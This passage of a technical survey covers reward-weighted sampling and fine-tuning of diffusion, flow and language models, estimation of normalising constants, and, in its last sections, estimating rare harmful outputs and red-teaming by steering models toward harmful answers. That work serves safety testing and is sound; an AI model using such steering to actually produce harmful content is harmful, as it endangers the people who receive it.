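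The difference can be large. For example, if the base model is again a standard Gaussian, the weight is concentrated near m with s² = 0.1 in its formula, and the penalty is half the squared control, then the deterministic flow moves each starting point z to (0.1z + m)/1.1. The resulting samples have the same mean as the target, 0.91m, but a standard deviation of 0.09 instead of 0.30. Each starting point moves to the best compromise between reward and distance, and no noise spreads the results out again.

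To save time, Guo and colleagues carry ℓ back through only the last few steps. On FLUX.2-Klein, a 4-billion-parameter model, this cut the time per update from 345 to 32 seconds. They justify this with a Gaussian calculation of where the control is strongest. The control peaks 80% of the way to the finished image if the noise has twice the standard deviation of the data, but only halfway if the two are equal, so the argument depends on the scale of the data. They also replace the squared penalty with higher powers. With a fourth power, the control grows as the cube root of the size of ℓ, which spreads the correction more evenly over the steps.

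Truncation also works with the stochastic sampler. On SiT-XL/2, a model with 675 million parameters, truncated stochastic Adjoint Matching raised HPSv2, the reward used in training, from 0.183 to 0.319. DRaFT-1 reached 0.296. For the deterministic versions, Guo and colleagues report gains on several preference scores and better diversity on both models.

### Retraining on weighted samples

Ordinary diffusion training would produce a model that samples from the target if the training images came from the target. *Generating DDPM-based Samples from Tilted Distributions* (2026) analyses the simplest approach, which is to reweight a fixed set of samples by φ and train a denoiser on the result. As with any importance sampling, this fails if the set contains few samples typical of the target.

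Denker, Padhy and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, repeat the procedure so that the proposal improves. In each round the program generates paths with the current model q, accepts them with probabilities based on the importance weight

w(path) = φ(x)·p0(path)/q(path)

and retrains the model on the accepted images. The program computes the weights during sampling, so they take no extra network evaluations. Training needs neither the reward's gradient nor differentiation through the sampling process, which makes the method usable for base models too large for methods that do.

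The ratio p0/q distinguishes this loop from the common practice of repeatedly fine-tuning on a model's best outputs. If each round in the two-token example accepted outputs in proportion to φ alone, exact retraining would raise the probability of BY from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first round, then to 0.8 and 0.94, overshooting the target of 0.5. With importance weights, every output has the same weight once the model matches the target, so further rounds leave it unchanged.

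Denker and colleagues prove that the penalised control objective improves in every round and identify the limit as the weighted target. They apply the method to class-conditional digits, super-resolution and Stable Diffusion. As with filtered fine-tuning of text, a finite batch can still miss a region of the target.

*Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* also approaches the target gradually, but it changes the velocity instead of filtering images. A small increase in the exponent λ of the weight φ^λ changes the average velocity at xₜ by about that increase times the covariance between velocity and reward. Suppose a noisy image could become a dog on the left, with velocity −1 and reward 1, or on the right, with velocity 1 and reward 0. If both are equally likely, the covariance is −0.5, so increasing λ by 0.1 shifts the velocity by about −0.05, towards the left. This method,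 too, needs only reward values. It gave competitive results on Stable Diffusion and the best reported results on a standard test system of interacting particles.

### Sampling from a density without any data

There are no pretrained models or training examples for that physical system. The probability of an arrangement x is proportional to exp(−E(x)), where E(x) is its energy in thermal units. A program can compute E(x) for any x, but, as with the weighted target, nobody knows the normalising constant or how to draw samples.

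Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo (2026), in *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models*, treat this as the same problem as fine-tuning. They take a Gaussian with variance v as the base density and define the reward as

r(x) = −E(x) + ‖x‖²/(2v)

Multiplying the Gaussian by exp(r(x)) cancels the Gaussian's exponent and leaves a density proportional to exp(−E(x)). In the running example, a standard Gaussian with weight exp(x), the energy is (x − 1)²/2 up to a constant.

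The base model is then simple enough to represent without a network. Its drift is linear, so the lean adjoint is the reward gradient times a known factor that depends only on t. Adjoint Sampling (Havens et al., 2025) uses this to skip the backward pass. It also stores only the finished sample and adds fresh noise to it many times to get many training points from one energy gradient. The earlier method iDEM estimates the score by averaging over many draws, which takes many energy evaluations per step, according to *Flow Sampling*. Adjoint Sampling's computational savings don't carry over to fine-tuning an image model, whose drift is a large network.

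Some recent methods cover both cases with one algorithm. *Newton Matching for Generative Modeling* (2026) trains a flow towards exp(τ·r(x)) times either a constant or a base model's density. *ATLAS* (2026) first trains a sampler for amorphous materials, and can then weight its target by the exponential of a desired property. The forces and the property's gradient together give the new target's score at any finished configuration, so fine-tuning repeats the original training, starting from the existing network. Where no reward function exists, *FestDPO* (2026) trains a few-step sampler on a fixed set of preference pairs.

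### How noisy the training signals are

Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo also compare the losses. Each loss trains a network to predict a quantity that varies from path to path, so the loss splits into two parts. The first measures how far the network's prediction is from the average of that quantity. The second is the variance around the average, which doesn't affect the expected gradient but makes individual gradients noisy. To compare methods fairly, they weight the noise levels so that, for the score-matching losses, the first part equals the KL divergence from the target's paths to the model's.

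| Loss | What the network learns to predict | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional score matching (ordinary denoising) | −ε/bₜ | Infinite |
| Target score matching | ∇log σ(x)/aₜ | Infinite |
| Novel score matching | (aₜ·∇log σ(x) − bₜ·ε)/(aₜ² + bₜ²) | Finite |
| Adjoint Matching and Adjoint Sampling | ℓ(t), as a correction to the base score | At most (v/2)·E‖∇r(x)‖² |

The first target grows without limit as the image becomes clean and bₜ approaches zero, and the second does so as the noise becomes heavy and aₜ approaches zero. Novel score matching mixes them so that each has little influence where it is unreliable. In the example with weight exp(x), the novel score matching target is always aₜ − xₜ and the lean adjoint is aₜ, so both have zero variance. The ordinary denoising target has a variance of aₜ²/bₜ², which is already 99 at bₜ = 0.1.

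A loss with infinite variance can still be useful. Ordinary diffusion training avoids the problem by weighting the noise levels differently, though the loss is then no longer a KL divergence between paths. A more practical difference between losses is which samples they need. The score-matching losses assume samples from the target. Developers can substitute the current model's own samples and hope that the samples improve, but Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo note that no theory guarantees convergence in that case. Adjoint Matching is designed to use the current model's samples.

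Its variance bound assumes that the base density has a single peak and curves at least as sharply as a Gaussian of variance v. This is a strong assumption, since a model of varied images has many peaks. Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo acknowledge this and argue that similar behaviour should hold as long as most of a path runs through regions that look like a single peak. The same assumption also gives a bound on ℓ(t). For the standard Gaussian example, this bound is aₜ times the size of the reward gradient, so the signal shrinks in heavy noise instead of exploding.

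They also adapt methods from thermodynamics that set a target for every noise level by gradually changing the reward from its starting form to r. These methods learn the velocity that keeps the samples matched to these targets. They work with any noise schedule, so they don't need memoryless noise.

The experiments cover only Adjoint Matching, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3 with ImageReward as the reward, so they don't test the ranking of the losses. Strengthening the reward again improved quality but reduced diversity. After training, deterministic sampling gave better ImageReward and HPSv2 scores on version 1.5, while noisy sampling appeared better on version 3. Raising the variance of the starting noise from 1 to 1.5 had no clear effect. This agrees with the theory, since the variance bound for Adjoint Matching doesn't depend on the starting noise's variance.

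## Sampling the input noise of a frozen generator

With a deterministic sampler, each starting noise leads to exactly one image. Fine-tuning methods that change only the later steps therefore have to add fresh noise during sampling to reach the target. The alternative is to keep the generator fixed and change which starting noises it receives.

### From outputs to noise

Write the generator as x = f(z), where z is standard Gaussian noise with density N(z). To sample the target, a program can draw z from the density N(z)·φ(f(z))/Z and run the generator once. To see why, take any set A of outputs, and let I(x) be 1 for outputs in A and 0 for all others. The probability that f(z) falls in A is

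∫ N(z)·φ(f(z))·I(f(z)) dz / Z

= E_p0[φ(x)·I(x)] / Z = σ(A)

The second line follows because the base model produces its outputs by drawing Gaussian noise and applying f. If A contains every output, the same step shows that Z has the same value in both spaces.

In the two-token example, suppose a generator returns BY when z is above 0.84, which happens with probability 0.2, and one of the other outputs otherwise. Multiplying the Gaussian density by 4 above 0.84 raises that region's weight to 0.8, equal to the weight of the rest, so half of the noise samples from the reweighted density produce BY.

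Evaluating the noise-space target up to Z takes the Gaussian formula, one run of the generator and one call to the scorer, but not the density p0(x). For a flow model, computing p0(x) would take hundreds of network evaluations. For a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a noise vector into an image in a single pass, p0(x) may not exist as a density over pixels, because the images can all lie on a thin surface in pixel space.

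*Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* (Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) proves the identity for maps that need not be invertible or smooth, so it covers GANs, variational autoencoders (VAEs, which decode random latent variables into images) and flow models. It also covers stochastic diffusion samplers if z includes the fresh noise of every step, though z then has many times more dimensions than the image. If a sampler generates those noises one at a time, each conditioned on the current noisy image, its training loss is the relative trajectory balance loss.

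Good outputs are as rare in noise space as in output space. The noise-space target has the same KL divergence from the Gaussian as σ has from the base model, since both equal the target's average of log(φ/Z). Drawing Gaussian noise samples and keeping the best result is therefore the same as best-of-N. Any gain has to come from methods that move through noise space or learn its structure.

### When the noise-space target is easier

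Suppose the base model produces numbers in two equally common clusters, centred at −10 and 10 with standard deviation 1, and the weight is 1 for the left cluster and 4 for the right. Between the clusters, the output density falls by a factor of more than 10²¹, so a Markov chain that takes small steps in output space would practically never cross. In noise space, where negative z gives the left cluster and positive z gives the right cluster, the target is a Gaussian whose density jumps by a factor of four at zero. A chain can cross that jump easily.

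Sampling in noise space helps here because the gap between the clusters comes from the base model, and the generator already maps neighboring regions of noise to opposite sides of it. It helps less when the weight itself is high only in a few isolated regions of noise. The map f can also be too steep. In the example, its slope at z = 0 is e⁵⁰, so tiny changes in the noise there produce entirely different outputs. Elsewhere, the gradient of log φ(f(z)) is almost zero and carries no information about the other cluster's higher weight.

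Venkatraman and colleagues therefore claim only that the noise-space target is often smoother, and illustrate this with two-dimensional examples. They add that the target can still have many peaks and dimensions. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (Om, Sim and colleagues, 2025) relies on this smoothness to search for designs that score well and satisfy constraints. The penalties for violating constraints split the target into separate peaks in design space, but the paper's illustration shows a much smoother target in noise space.

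### Training a small model to supply the noise

Outsourced diffusion sampling trains a second diffusion model to generate input noise for the frozen generator. The noise model's target is N(z)·φ(f(z)). Training uses a trajectory-balance loss, which does not require the scorer or the generator to be differentiable. Sampling runs the noise model, typically for 20 to 25 steps, and then the generator.

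The following table compares average log rewards for the base model, a Markov chain in noise space and the trained noise model. The chain uses gradients in the image tasks and random steps for proteins.

| Generator and task | Dimensions of noise / output | Base | Markov chain | Noise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, CIFAR-10 classes | 128 / 3,072 | −5.37 | −3.26 | −3.84 |
| Flow, CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 / 3,072 | −5.88 | −2.80 | −3.35 |
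| VAE, faces matching a caption | 5,120 / 196,608 | −1.94 | −1.20 | 0.98 |
| GAN, faces matching a caption | 512 / 196,608 | −1.52 | −0.62 | 1.23 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, difficult prompts | 65,536 / 786,432 | 0.79 | – | 1.27 |
| FoldFlow 2, protein structures | 448 / 448 | −1.33 | −0.64 | 0.42 |

On CIFAR-10, the chain reaches higher classifier scores, but the noise model's images are closer to real images of the class. Their Fréchet inception distance is 34.3, compared with 46.7 for the flow. Adjoint Matching, which fine-tunes the flow itself using the classifier's gradient, has a much lower distance of 19.5. Venkatraman and colleagues report that training took about 5 hours for the noise model and 12 for their own implementation of Adjoint Matching.

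None of these methods seems to have reached the target. As calculated earlier, the target's average log probability is at least −2.30 when the ten classes are about equally common, but even Adjoint Matching averages −3.09.

The face experiments show the clearest advantage over Markov chains, which often stayed in regions of low reward. They also show that a lower-dimensional noise space can still be hard to explore. The VAE has 36 groups of latent variables, and Venkatraman and colleagues made the problem manageable by sampling only the first four, which capture most of the visible variation. Diversity fell from 0.36 to 0.26 for the GAN and from 0.30 to 0.26 for the VAE.

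For Stable Diffusion 3, tuning the guidance strength separately for each prompt raised ImageReward only from 0.79 to 0.84, while the noise model reached 1.27 with a small loss of diversity (0.19 to 0.16). The test covered four prompts, chosen because the base model found them difficult, and the score is the one used in training. (The per-prompt scores average only 1.16, apparently because the paper prints one prompt's results twice.)

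For proteins, the reward favours a mixture of structural elements, especially the β-sheets that generators tend to produce too rarely. Adjoint Matching doesn't apply because the reward isn't differentiable and the flow has no equivalent stochastic sampler. The noise model beat the chain while using half as much GPU time. But training was unstable and sometimes collapsed, so Venkatraman and colleagues saved the model every 100 updates and evaluated the version with the highest reward. The result is good evidence that the method finds high-reward proteins, but weak evidence that it samples them in the right proportions.

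The second model's extra steps can mostly be removed. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a one-step copy of the noise model. Its CIFAR-10 images had a Fréchet distance of 33.9, compared with 38.7 for the original in the same test.

### Markov chains over the starting noise

A program can also search noise space separately for each prompt, without training. In *Ψ-Sampler*, Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025) run a Metropolis–Hastings chain over the starting noise and use states from the chain as the initial particles for particle steering. They argue that the starting noise matters most because the reward's influence on each step shrinks as the sampler adds less noise.

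Running the full generator at every step of the chain would take too long, so the method scores the clean image x̂(z) that the model predicts directly from pure noise. The chain's target is N(z)·exp(r(x̂(z))/β). This only approximates the best starting distribution, and it is most accurate for models distilled to generate in a few steps, because their first predictions are already fairly clear.

The difficulty is the dimension, which is 65,536 for the image model FLUX. An ordinary Langevin proposal moves z a little along the gradient of the log target and adds noise:

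z′ = z + (ε/2)·(−z + ∇r(x̂(z))/β) + √ε·ξ

Here ε is the step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. Even without a reward, this move slightly inflates the variance of every coordinate, and the acceptance rule has to correct the combined error. The average log acceptance ratio without a reward is −dε³/32, where d is the dimension. For FLUX, this is −0.26 at ε = 0.05, and the chain accepts about 72% of moves. At ε = 0.5 it is −256, and the chain almost never moves.

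The preconditioned Crank–Nicolson Langevin proposal shrinks the old noise by exactly the amount needed to make room for the new:

z′ = ρ·z + √(1 − ρ²)·(ξ + (√ε/2)·∇r(x̂(z))/β), with ρ = (1 − ε/4)/(1 + ε/4)

Without a reward, z′ is again exactly standard Gaussian, because ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, and the chain accepts every move in any dimension. When a reward is added, only its term in the target can cause rejections, so Yoon and colleagues could use a step size of 0.5, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary proposal.

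They tested the method on FLUX, using the same number of function evaluations for every row below. The methods that search for starting noise use half of their evaluations for the search and steer half as many particles.

| Source of starting noise | Objects in the requested boxes (higher is better) | Error in number of objects (lower is better) | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.417 | 1.804 | 6.853 |
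| Best of many Gaussian draws | 0.425 | 1.077 | 6.879 |
| Chain, ordinary Langevin proposal | 0.401 | 1.601 | 6.909 |
| Chain, preconditioned proposal | 0.467 | 0.850 | 7.012 |

For counting, much of the gain comes from choosing good starting noises. Measured by a second counting model that the sampler never used, the share of images with exactly the right number of objects also rose, from 27.5% to 32.5%. The method requires a differentiable reward.

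### Escaping a single peak

A chain that moves in modest steps can settle on a partial solution, such as a layout with two of four objects in place, because every small change makes the image worse. Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, run four chains with the reward divided by increasing temperatures, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8. As with the parallel chains for power sampling, neighbouring chains periodically propose exchanges. An exchange between chains at temperatures T and T′, with T′ the hotter, has acceptance probability

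min(1, exp[(1/T − 1/T′)·(r′ − r)/β])

where r and r′ are the rewards of their current predicted images. The Gaussian densities cancel. Only the chain at temperature 1 supplies starting noises for steering.

Oh and colleagues compared the methods on FLUX.1-schnell, a few-step model, with 1,000 reward evaluations each. In the third row, four chains run without exchanges, and the noises come from the chain with the highest reward.

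| Source of starting noise | Layout match, all prompts | Layout match, complex prompts | Count error, simple prompts | Count error, complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.352 | 0.261 | 1.305 | 3.250 |
| Ψ-Sampler | 0.348 | 0.239 | 0.644 | 4.181 |
| Best of four chains | 0.363 | 0.265 | 0.763 | 2.463 |
| Parallel tempering | 0.376 | 0.266 | 0.963 | 1.725 |

Tempering clearly helps with complex counting prompts, but Ψ-Sampler is better on simple ones, where chains may rarely get stuck. For complex layouts, tempering and the best of four chains reach almost the same reward, but tempering's images score far higher on ImageReward (1.41 compared with 0.78).

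The table also weakens the case for Ψ-Sampler. On these prompts, it has a slightly lower layout score and a larger overall count error than Gaussian starting noise, whereas Yoon and colleagues found clear gains on both tasks. Each group has only 20 to 30 prompts, so the choice of prompts could explain much of the difference.

### Retraining the generator from samples alone

A frozen generator returns only outputs that some noise produces, so even a perfect noise sampler cannot repair details that the generator never learned to produce. This limit mattered on CIFAR-10, where the GAN's images remained about twice as far from the real ones as the flow's (68.1 compared with 34.3), with the same classifier and method.

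*Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* keeps the noise Gaussian and changes f instead. Its method, FAV, is meant for generators that offer neither a density nor a denoising path to train on. It needs only samples from the generator and from the base distribution, plus the reward's gradient or an estimate of it from reward values. Each update generates a batch, works out how every sample x should move, and trains the generator to return the moved sample from the same noise. The move is proportional to the average, over the generated samples x′, of

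k(x′, x)·(∇log p0(x′) + ∇r(x′)/β) + ∇k(x′, x)

The kernel k is large for nearby samples and small for distant ones. Its gradient is taken with respect to x′. The first term pulls samples towards high target density, and the second pushes them apart so that they don't gather at one peak. This rule is called Stein variational gradient descent.

Since a GAN has no known score, FAV estimates ∇log p0 by placing a small Gaussian around each base sample. This blurs the base distribution, so the target becomes the blurred distribution times the weight. For a standard Gaussian base with weight exp(x), a kernel of width 0.5 gives a target with mean 1.25 and variance 1.25, where both should be 1. A narrower kernel reduces the bias but needs more samples. For images, FAV measures distances between pretrained encoder features, because pixel distances are a poor measure of visual similarity.

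In a test with eight Gaussian clusters, FAV came closer to the target than a penalised policy gradient and Adjoint Matching, both of which performed worse when the generator used only a few steps. FAV also fine-tuned a GAN, several few-step image models and SANA-Sprint, a text-to-image model that produces 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images.

In robotics, the base distribution is a set of recorded actions and the reward is their estimated return. FAV had the best average over 56 tasks, though not in every group of tasks. It scored 87 in a large maze, compared with 81 for the best earlier method, but 5 in a maze for a humanoid robot, where another method scored 11.

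### Noise inside a language model

Text generation has no continuous starting noise, but a program can add some. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) adds a Gaussian vector to the input of the model's final layer at every position, then always takes the most probable token. The text is then a deterministic function of the vectors, so the identity applies. However, the method reweights a base distribution produced by greedy decoding with added noise, which differs from the language model's ordinary sampling distribution.

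Their method, AISP, approximates the weighted noise by a Gaussian of fixed variance s² and learns only its mean u at each position. It starts with u = 0 and repeats three steps.

1. Draw 32 sets of vectors around the current mean and generate a text from each.
2. Give each text a weight proportional to exp(r/β − Σ u·v/s²), where the sum runs over positions.
3. Replace the mean by the weighted average of the vectors.

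The second term in the exponent is the importance correction for drawing from the shifted Gaussian. In practice, Kanai and colleagues weaken it, which lets the mean drift further from zero. After 32 rounds, the program returns the highest-scoring text it has generated, so the output isn't a sample from the target. With a single round and β close to zero, the method is best-of-N over noisy greedy texts.

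AISP beat best-of-1,024 with ordinary sampling in all 12 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset, using the same number of texts. The largest gain was from −3.43 to −2.39, for Gemma 3 4B on questions from Reddit, and three of the other gains were below 0.1. In one combination, best-of-1,024 with Gaussian noise and no learned mean was slightly better than AISP (−4.91 versus −4.96). When GPT-4 compared AISP's answers with those of ordinary best-of-1,024, AISP was ahead in nine combinations, tied in two and behind in one. Three of the nine leads were below three percentage points.

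AISP has to run its rounds one after another, whereas best-of-N can generate all its texts in parallel. Kanai and colleagues recover most of the lost time by processing several prompts together. With four prompts and eight texts per prompt in each round, AISP took 9.35 seconds per prompt, compared with 6.83 for best-of-32. Grouping prompts of similar length reduced AISP's time to 7.38 seconds.

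## Estimating the normalising constant

Rewards and benchmark scores don't measure how close a sampler is to its target. The two KL divergences do, and both contain the normalising constant Z:

KL(q‖σ) = E_q[log(q(x)/(p0(x)φ(x)))] + log Z

KL(σ‖q) = E_σ[log(p0(x)φ(x)/q(x))] − log Z

We can estimate the first term of each line by averaging over samples, drawn from the model q for the first line and from the target for the second. In the two-token example, with the base model as q, the reverse KL is −0.277 + 0.470 = 0.193 and the forward KL is 0.693 − 0.470 = 0.223. We can rank two models on the same target without Z, because it cancels from the difference between their KLs, but we need Z to tell how close the better model is to the target.

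Z is also useful in its own right. If the weight is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for all others, Z is the probability that the base model produces a harmful output.

### A bound from each side

The average importance weight of K outputs drawn from a proposal q is an unbiased estimate Ẑ of the normalising constant Z. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the expected value of log Ẑ is a lower bound on log Z. An upper bound requires one exact sample from the target.

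To derive both, let Q be the probability of drawing a given batch x₁, …, x_K entirely from q. Let S be the probability of the same batch if one slot, chosen at random, holds an exact target sample and the rest come from q. The ratio of the two is

S/Q = (1/K)·Σ σ(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) = Ẑ/Z

Taking logarithms and averaging over each kind of batch gives

E_Q[log Ẑ] = log Z − KL(Q‖S)

E_S[log Ẑ] = log Z + KL(S‖Q)

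The first average is therefore a lower bound and the second is an upper bound, and the gap between them is the sum of two KL divergences between batches.

The gap also limits the error of the sampler's output. Suppose the program returns one member of the batch with probability proportional to its weight. If the batch came from S, this weight is also proportional to the probability that the member is the exact sample, so the returned output follows the target. If the batch came from Q, the output follows the sampler's own distribution, q_K. Applying the same selection rule to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them, so

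KL(q_K‖σ) ≤ log Z − lower bound

KL(σ‖q_K) ≤ upper bound − log Z

The table applies this to the two-token example, with the base model as the proposal and log Z = 0.470.

| Draws K | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap | Actual reverse KL + forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.277 | 0.693 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| 4 | 0.402 | 0.537 | 0.135 | 0.057 |
| 16 | 0.452 | 0.487 | 0.035 | 0.004 |

Zhao and colleagues extend the upper bound to sequential Monte Carlo, an extension they believe is new. Ẑ is then the product of the particles' average weights from each resampling round. For the upper bound, the exact sample must be kept in every round, though resampling may also copy it. The same algebra works for complete denoising paths in diffusion models, and the resulting gap also limits the error in the images.

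The exact sample is the hard part. The base model can supply one for infilling, and rejection sampling can supply one for weights that are probabilities, but this may take very long. When Zhao and colleagues raised a classifier's probability to the tenth power to get more strongly toxic stories, they had no exact samples and could show only an example. (Rejection sampling would still be valid there, because the weight never exceeds 1, but it would accept far fewer stories.)

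### Measured distances for small models

Zhao and colleagues used the bounds to compare six ways of training a sampler on three tasks. The first was to continue a children's story by 20 tokens with the 33-million-parameter TinyStories model, weighting each continuation by a classifier's probability that the text is toxic. The second was to write ten tokens of a product review with GPT-2 Medium, weighting each review by the probability of a one-star rating. The third was to fill in 15 tokens of a story before a known ending of ten tokens. Each cell gives the reverse KL and then the forward KL, with the lowest value of each kind in bold.

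| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 / **1.07** | **0.55** / **0.47** | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| Noise-contrastive classification (SIXO) | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| Classification of prefixes (FUDGE) | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
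| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | **13.27** / **4.90** |
| PPO | **0.98** / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

The first four methods learn a value function, and the table reports results for single samples from the value-weighted proposal. The last two train the proposal directly.

On toxic stories, the results match the training objectives. PPO, which minimises the reverse KL, has the lowest reverse KL, and contrastive twist learning, which minimises a forward KL, has the lowest forward KL, slightly below that of the distributional policy gradient. On reviews, PPO has the highest KL in both directions, although its results varied widely between runs. Minimising a divergence in training therefore doesn't guarantee the lowest final value.

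For infilling, exact target samples were available for training. The distributional policy gradient can learn directly from them, whereas PPO learns only from its own samples. Contrastive twist learning also uses exact samples, but it needs several comparison texts per ending, so a batch of the same size contained fewer endings. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the distributional policy gradient may be preferable when exact samples are available, and contrastive twist learning when they are not.

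The estimates of log Z used 500 samples at a time and had tight bounds. An error in log Z would shift every method's divergence by the same amount, so the differences between methods would not change. The forward KL for the first two tasks also required 2,000 exact samples from the target, which took several hours of rejection sampling for the stories. A kind of story that makes up 0.01% of the target would probably not appear even in 2,000 samples.

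This is early evidence from small models and very short texts. Exact samples become rarer as the target moves away from the base model, so the upper bound is hardest to obtain for the targets where a sampler is most likely to fail.

### What the usual checks miss

Researchers usually rely on diagnostics that need less computation, but these can all look good for a sampler that is far from its target. In the two-token example, a proposal might open with B once in a million attempts and otherwise behave like the target. In a batch of 1,000 draws, almost certainly every output starts with A and has a weight of 0.6. The effective sample size is then 1,000, the maximum possible, and repeated runs give the same estimate of 0.6 for Z. The true value of Z is 1.6, and the target starts with B in 62.5% of cases.

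The two-sided bounds differ by 4.6, which shows that something is wrong. The lower bound is about −0.5. The upper bound is about 4.1, because the exact sample starts with B more often than not, and such an output has a weight of about a million.

A similar failure can occur with a pass-or-fail weight. In the rare-event test described earlier, which used a 99% toxicity threshold, Zhao and colleagues added 10⁻¹⁶ to every weight to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If no draw passes the threshold, all the weights equal this tiny number, and the effective sample size would again be perfect. One can still tell that the batch contains no successes from the lower bound, which is about −36.

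A low number of surviving ancestors is a warning sign, but a high number is little reassurance, because a program that never resamples keeps every ancestor even when its proposal is poor.

A researcher cannot tell how diverse the samples should be without knowing the target. A model that returned AX, AY, BX and BY equally often would be more diverse than the target but would return BY half as often as it should. Low diversity may be correct if the target is concentrated.

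Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure how a model distributes probability among correct answers. In the earlier example with two correct solutions, the target gives the common one probability 0.909 and the rare one 0.091. A model that always writes the common one is 100% accurate and has a reverse KL of only 0.095, but its forward KL is infinite.

Without an exact sample, the single-draw lower bound still ranks models by reverse KL, but it can't reveal a region that they all miss.

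### The probability of a rare output

A failure that occurs once in a million responses would occur about a thousand times in a billion. Measuring its probability to within 10% by ordinary sampling takes about 100 million draws. If n draws contain no failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 3/n.

Importance sampling can do much better if its proposal often produces failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build such a proposal from the model under test. They steer the model's internal activations to create a version that is similar to the original but more likely to give harmful answers. They then sample from that version and use importance weights to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer to the same query. They report estimates of probabilities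 around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

Because Ẑ is never negative and equals the true probability Z on average, it can exceed ten times Z in at most a tenth of runs, but no similar limit applies to how often it falls far below Z. If the unsafe version hardly ever produces one kind of harmful answer, most runs will leave out that kind's share of the probability, and the model will look safer than it is.

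Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a related problem with random inputs. They estimate how often a model that always returns its most probable next token will return a particular token. The base distribution is over inputs, and the weight is 1 if the model returns that token and 0 otherwise. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight types of input, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. For each combination of model and input type, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once. They compared two importance sampling methods with two that extrapolate from the model's internal activations.

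- Independent token gradients: raise the probability of each input token according to its average effect on the score of the rare output, treating the positions separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings: run a Markov chain over whole inputs, with the input distribution weighted by exp(score of the rare output/temperature) as its target.
- Quadratic logit decomposition: record the final activations for n inputs, split each into two uncorrelated parts and combine every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial activations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the rare output.
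- Gaussian logit difference: fit a normal distribution to the gap between the rare output's score and the highest score, and read off the probability that the gap closes.

Both importance sampling methods beat the decomposition, which beat the Gaussian fit. The Gaussian fit was barely better than always guessing the best constant. Independent gradients did better on the smaller models and Metropolis–Hastings on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

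The scoring rule was p/q − log(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. It penalises an estimate ten times too low more heavily than one ten times too high (6.7 against 1.4), which suits a safety measure. But many raw estimates were zero, for which the score is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to other tokens, whose true probabilities they had measured with about four billion samples. Someone testing a real system would have no such measurements for the rarest failures.

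Importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, which can be impossible even when the failure's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of how often that output occurs. They therefore remain interested in extrapolating from activations, despite the method's weaker results. However, decomposing the activations into two parts relies on those parts being independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

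The tokens in their random inputs are independent of each other, and their rare events are single tokens, which a developer could filter out. The harmful behaviour that worries developers usually involves long texts or series of actions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also works with activations, but samples them adaptively by multilevel splitting. Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of easier ones. For example, if a tenth of the samples pass each of six successive thresholds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁶. The literature is growing quickly, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) both appeared in September 2026.

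### Finding varied failures

According to Wu and Hilton, any red-teaming method becomes an importance sampling method for estimating probabilities if the tester can compute the ratio of each example's original probability to its probability under the search. Without that ratio, the tester learns from a successful search that a failure exists, but not how common it is.

The choice of target also affects which failures a tester finds. A search for the single worst output may keep returning variants of one failure. Sampling from the base model conditional on failure yields each kind of failure in proportion to how often the model would produce it, so common failures dominate but other kinds also turn up. A tester who wants more of the unusual kinds can change the weight.

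Most automated red-teaming searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. The methods in this section that sample responses keep the prompt fixed and search for bad answers the model might give. They can therefore reveal rare failures on ordinary requests and help collect more bad answers to a prompt that a red team has already found.

### Making failures rarer

Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model happens to produce it. As training succeeds, the model produces fewer bad answers, so training does less to suppress them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes training a second model to keep finding them. This model's target is the current language model's distribution multiplied by exp(−r(x)/β), which favours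 low-reward answers. The method, RePULSe, repeats four operations.

1. Draw answers from the language model and compute the usual policy gradient.
2. Draw answers from the second model and give them importance weights towards the low-reward target.
3. Update the language model with the policy gradient, plus a term that lowers the log probability of the weighted bad answers.
4. Train the second model to follow the target, which changes as the language model improves.

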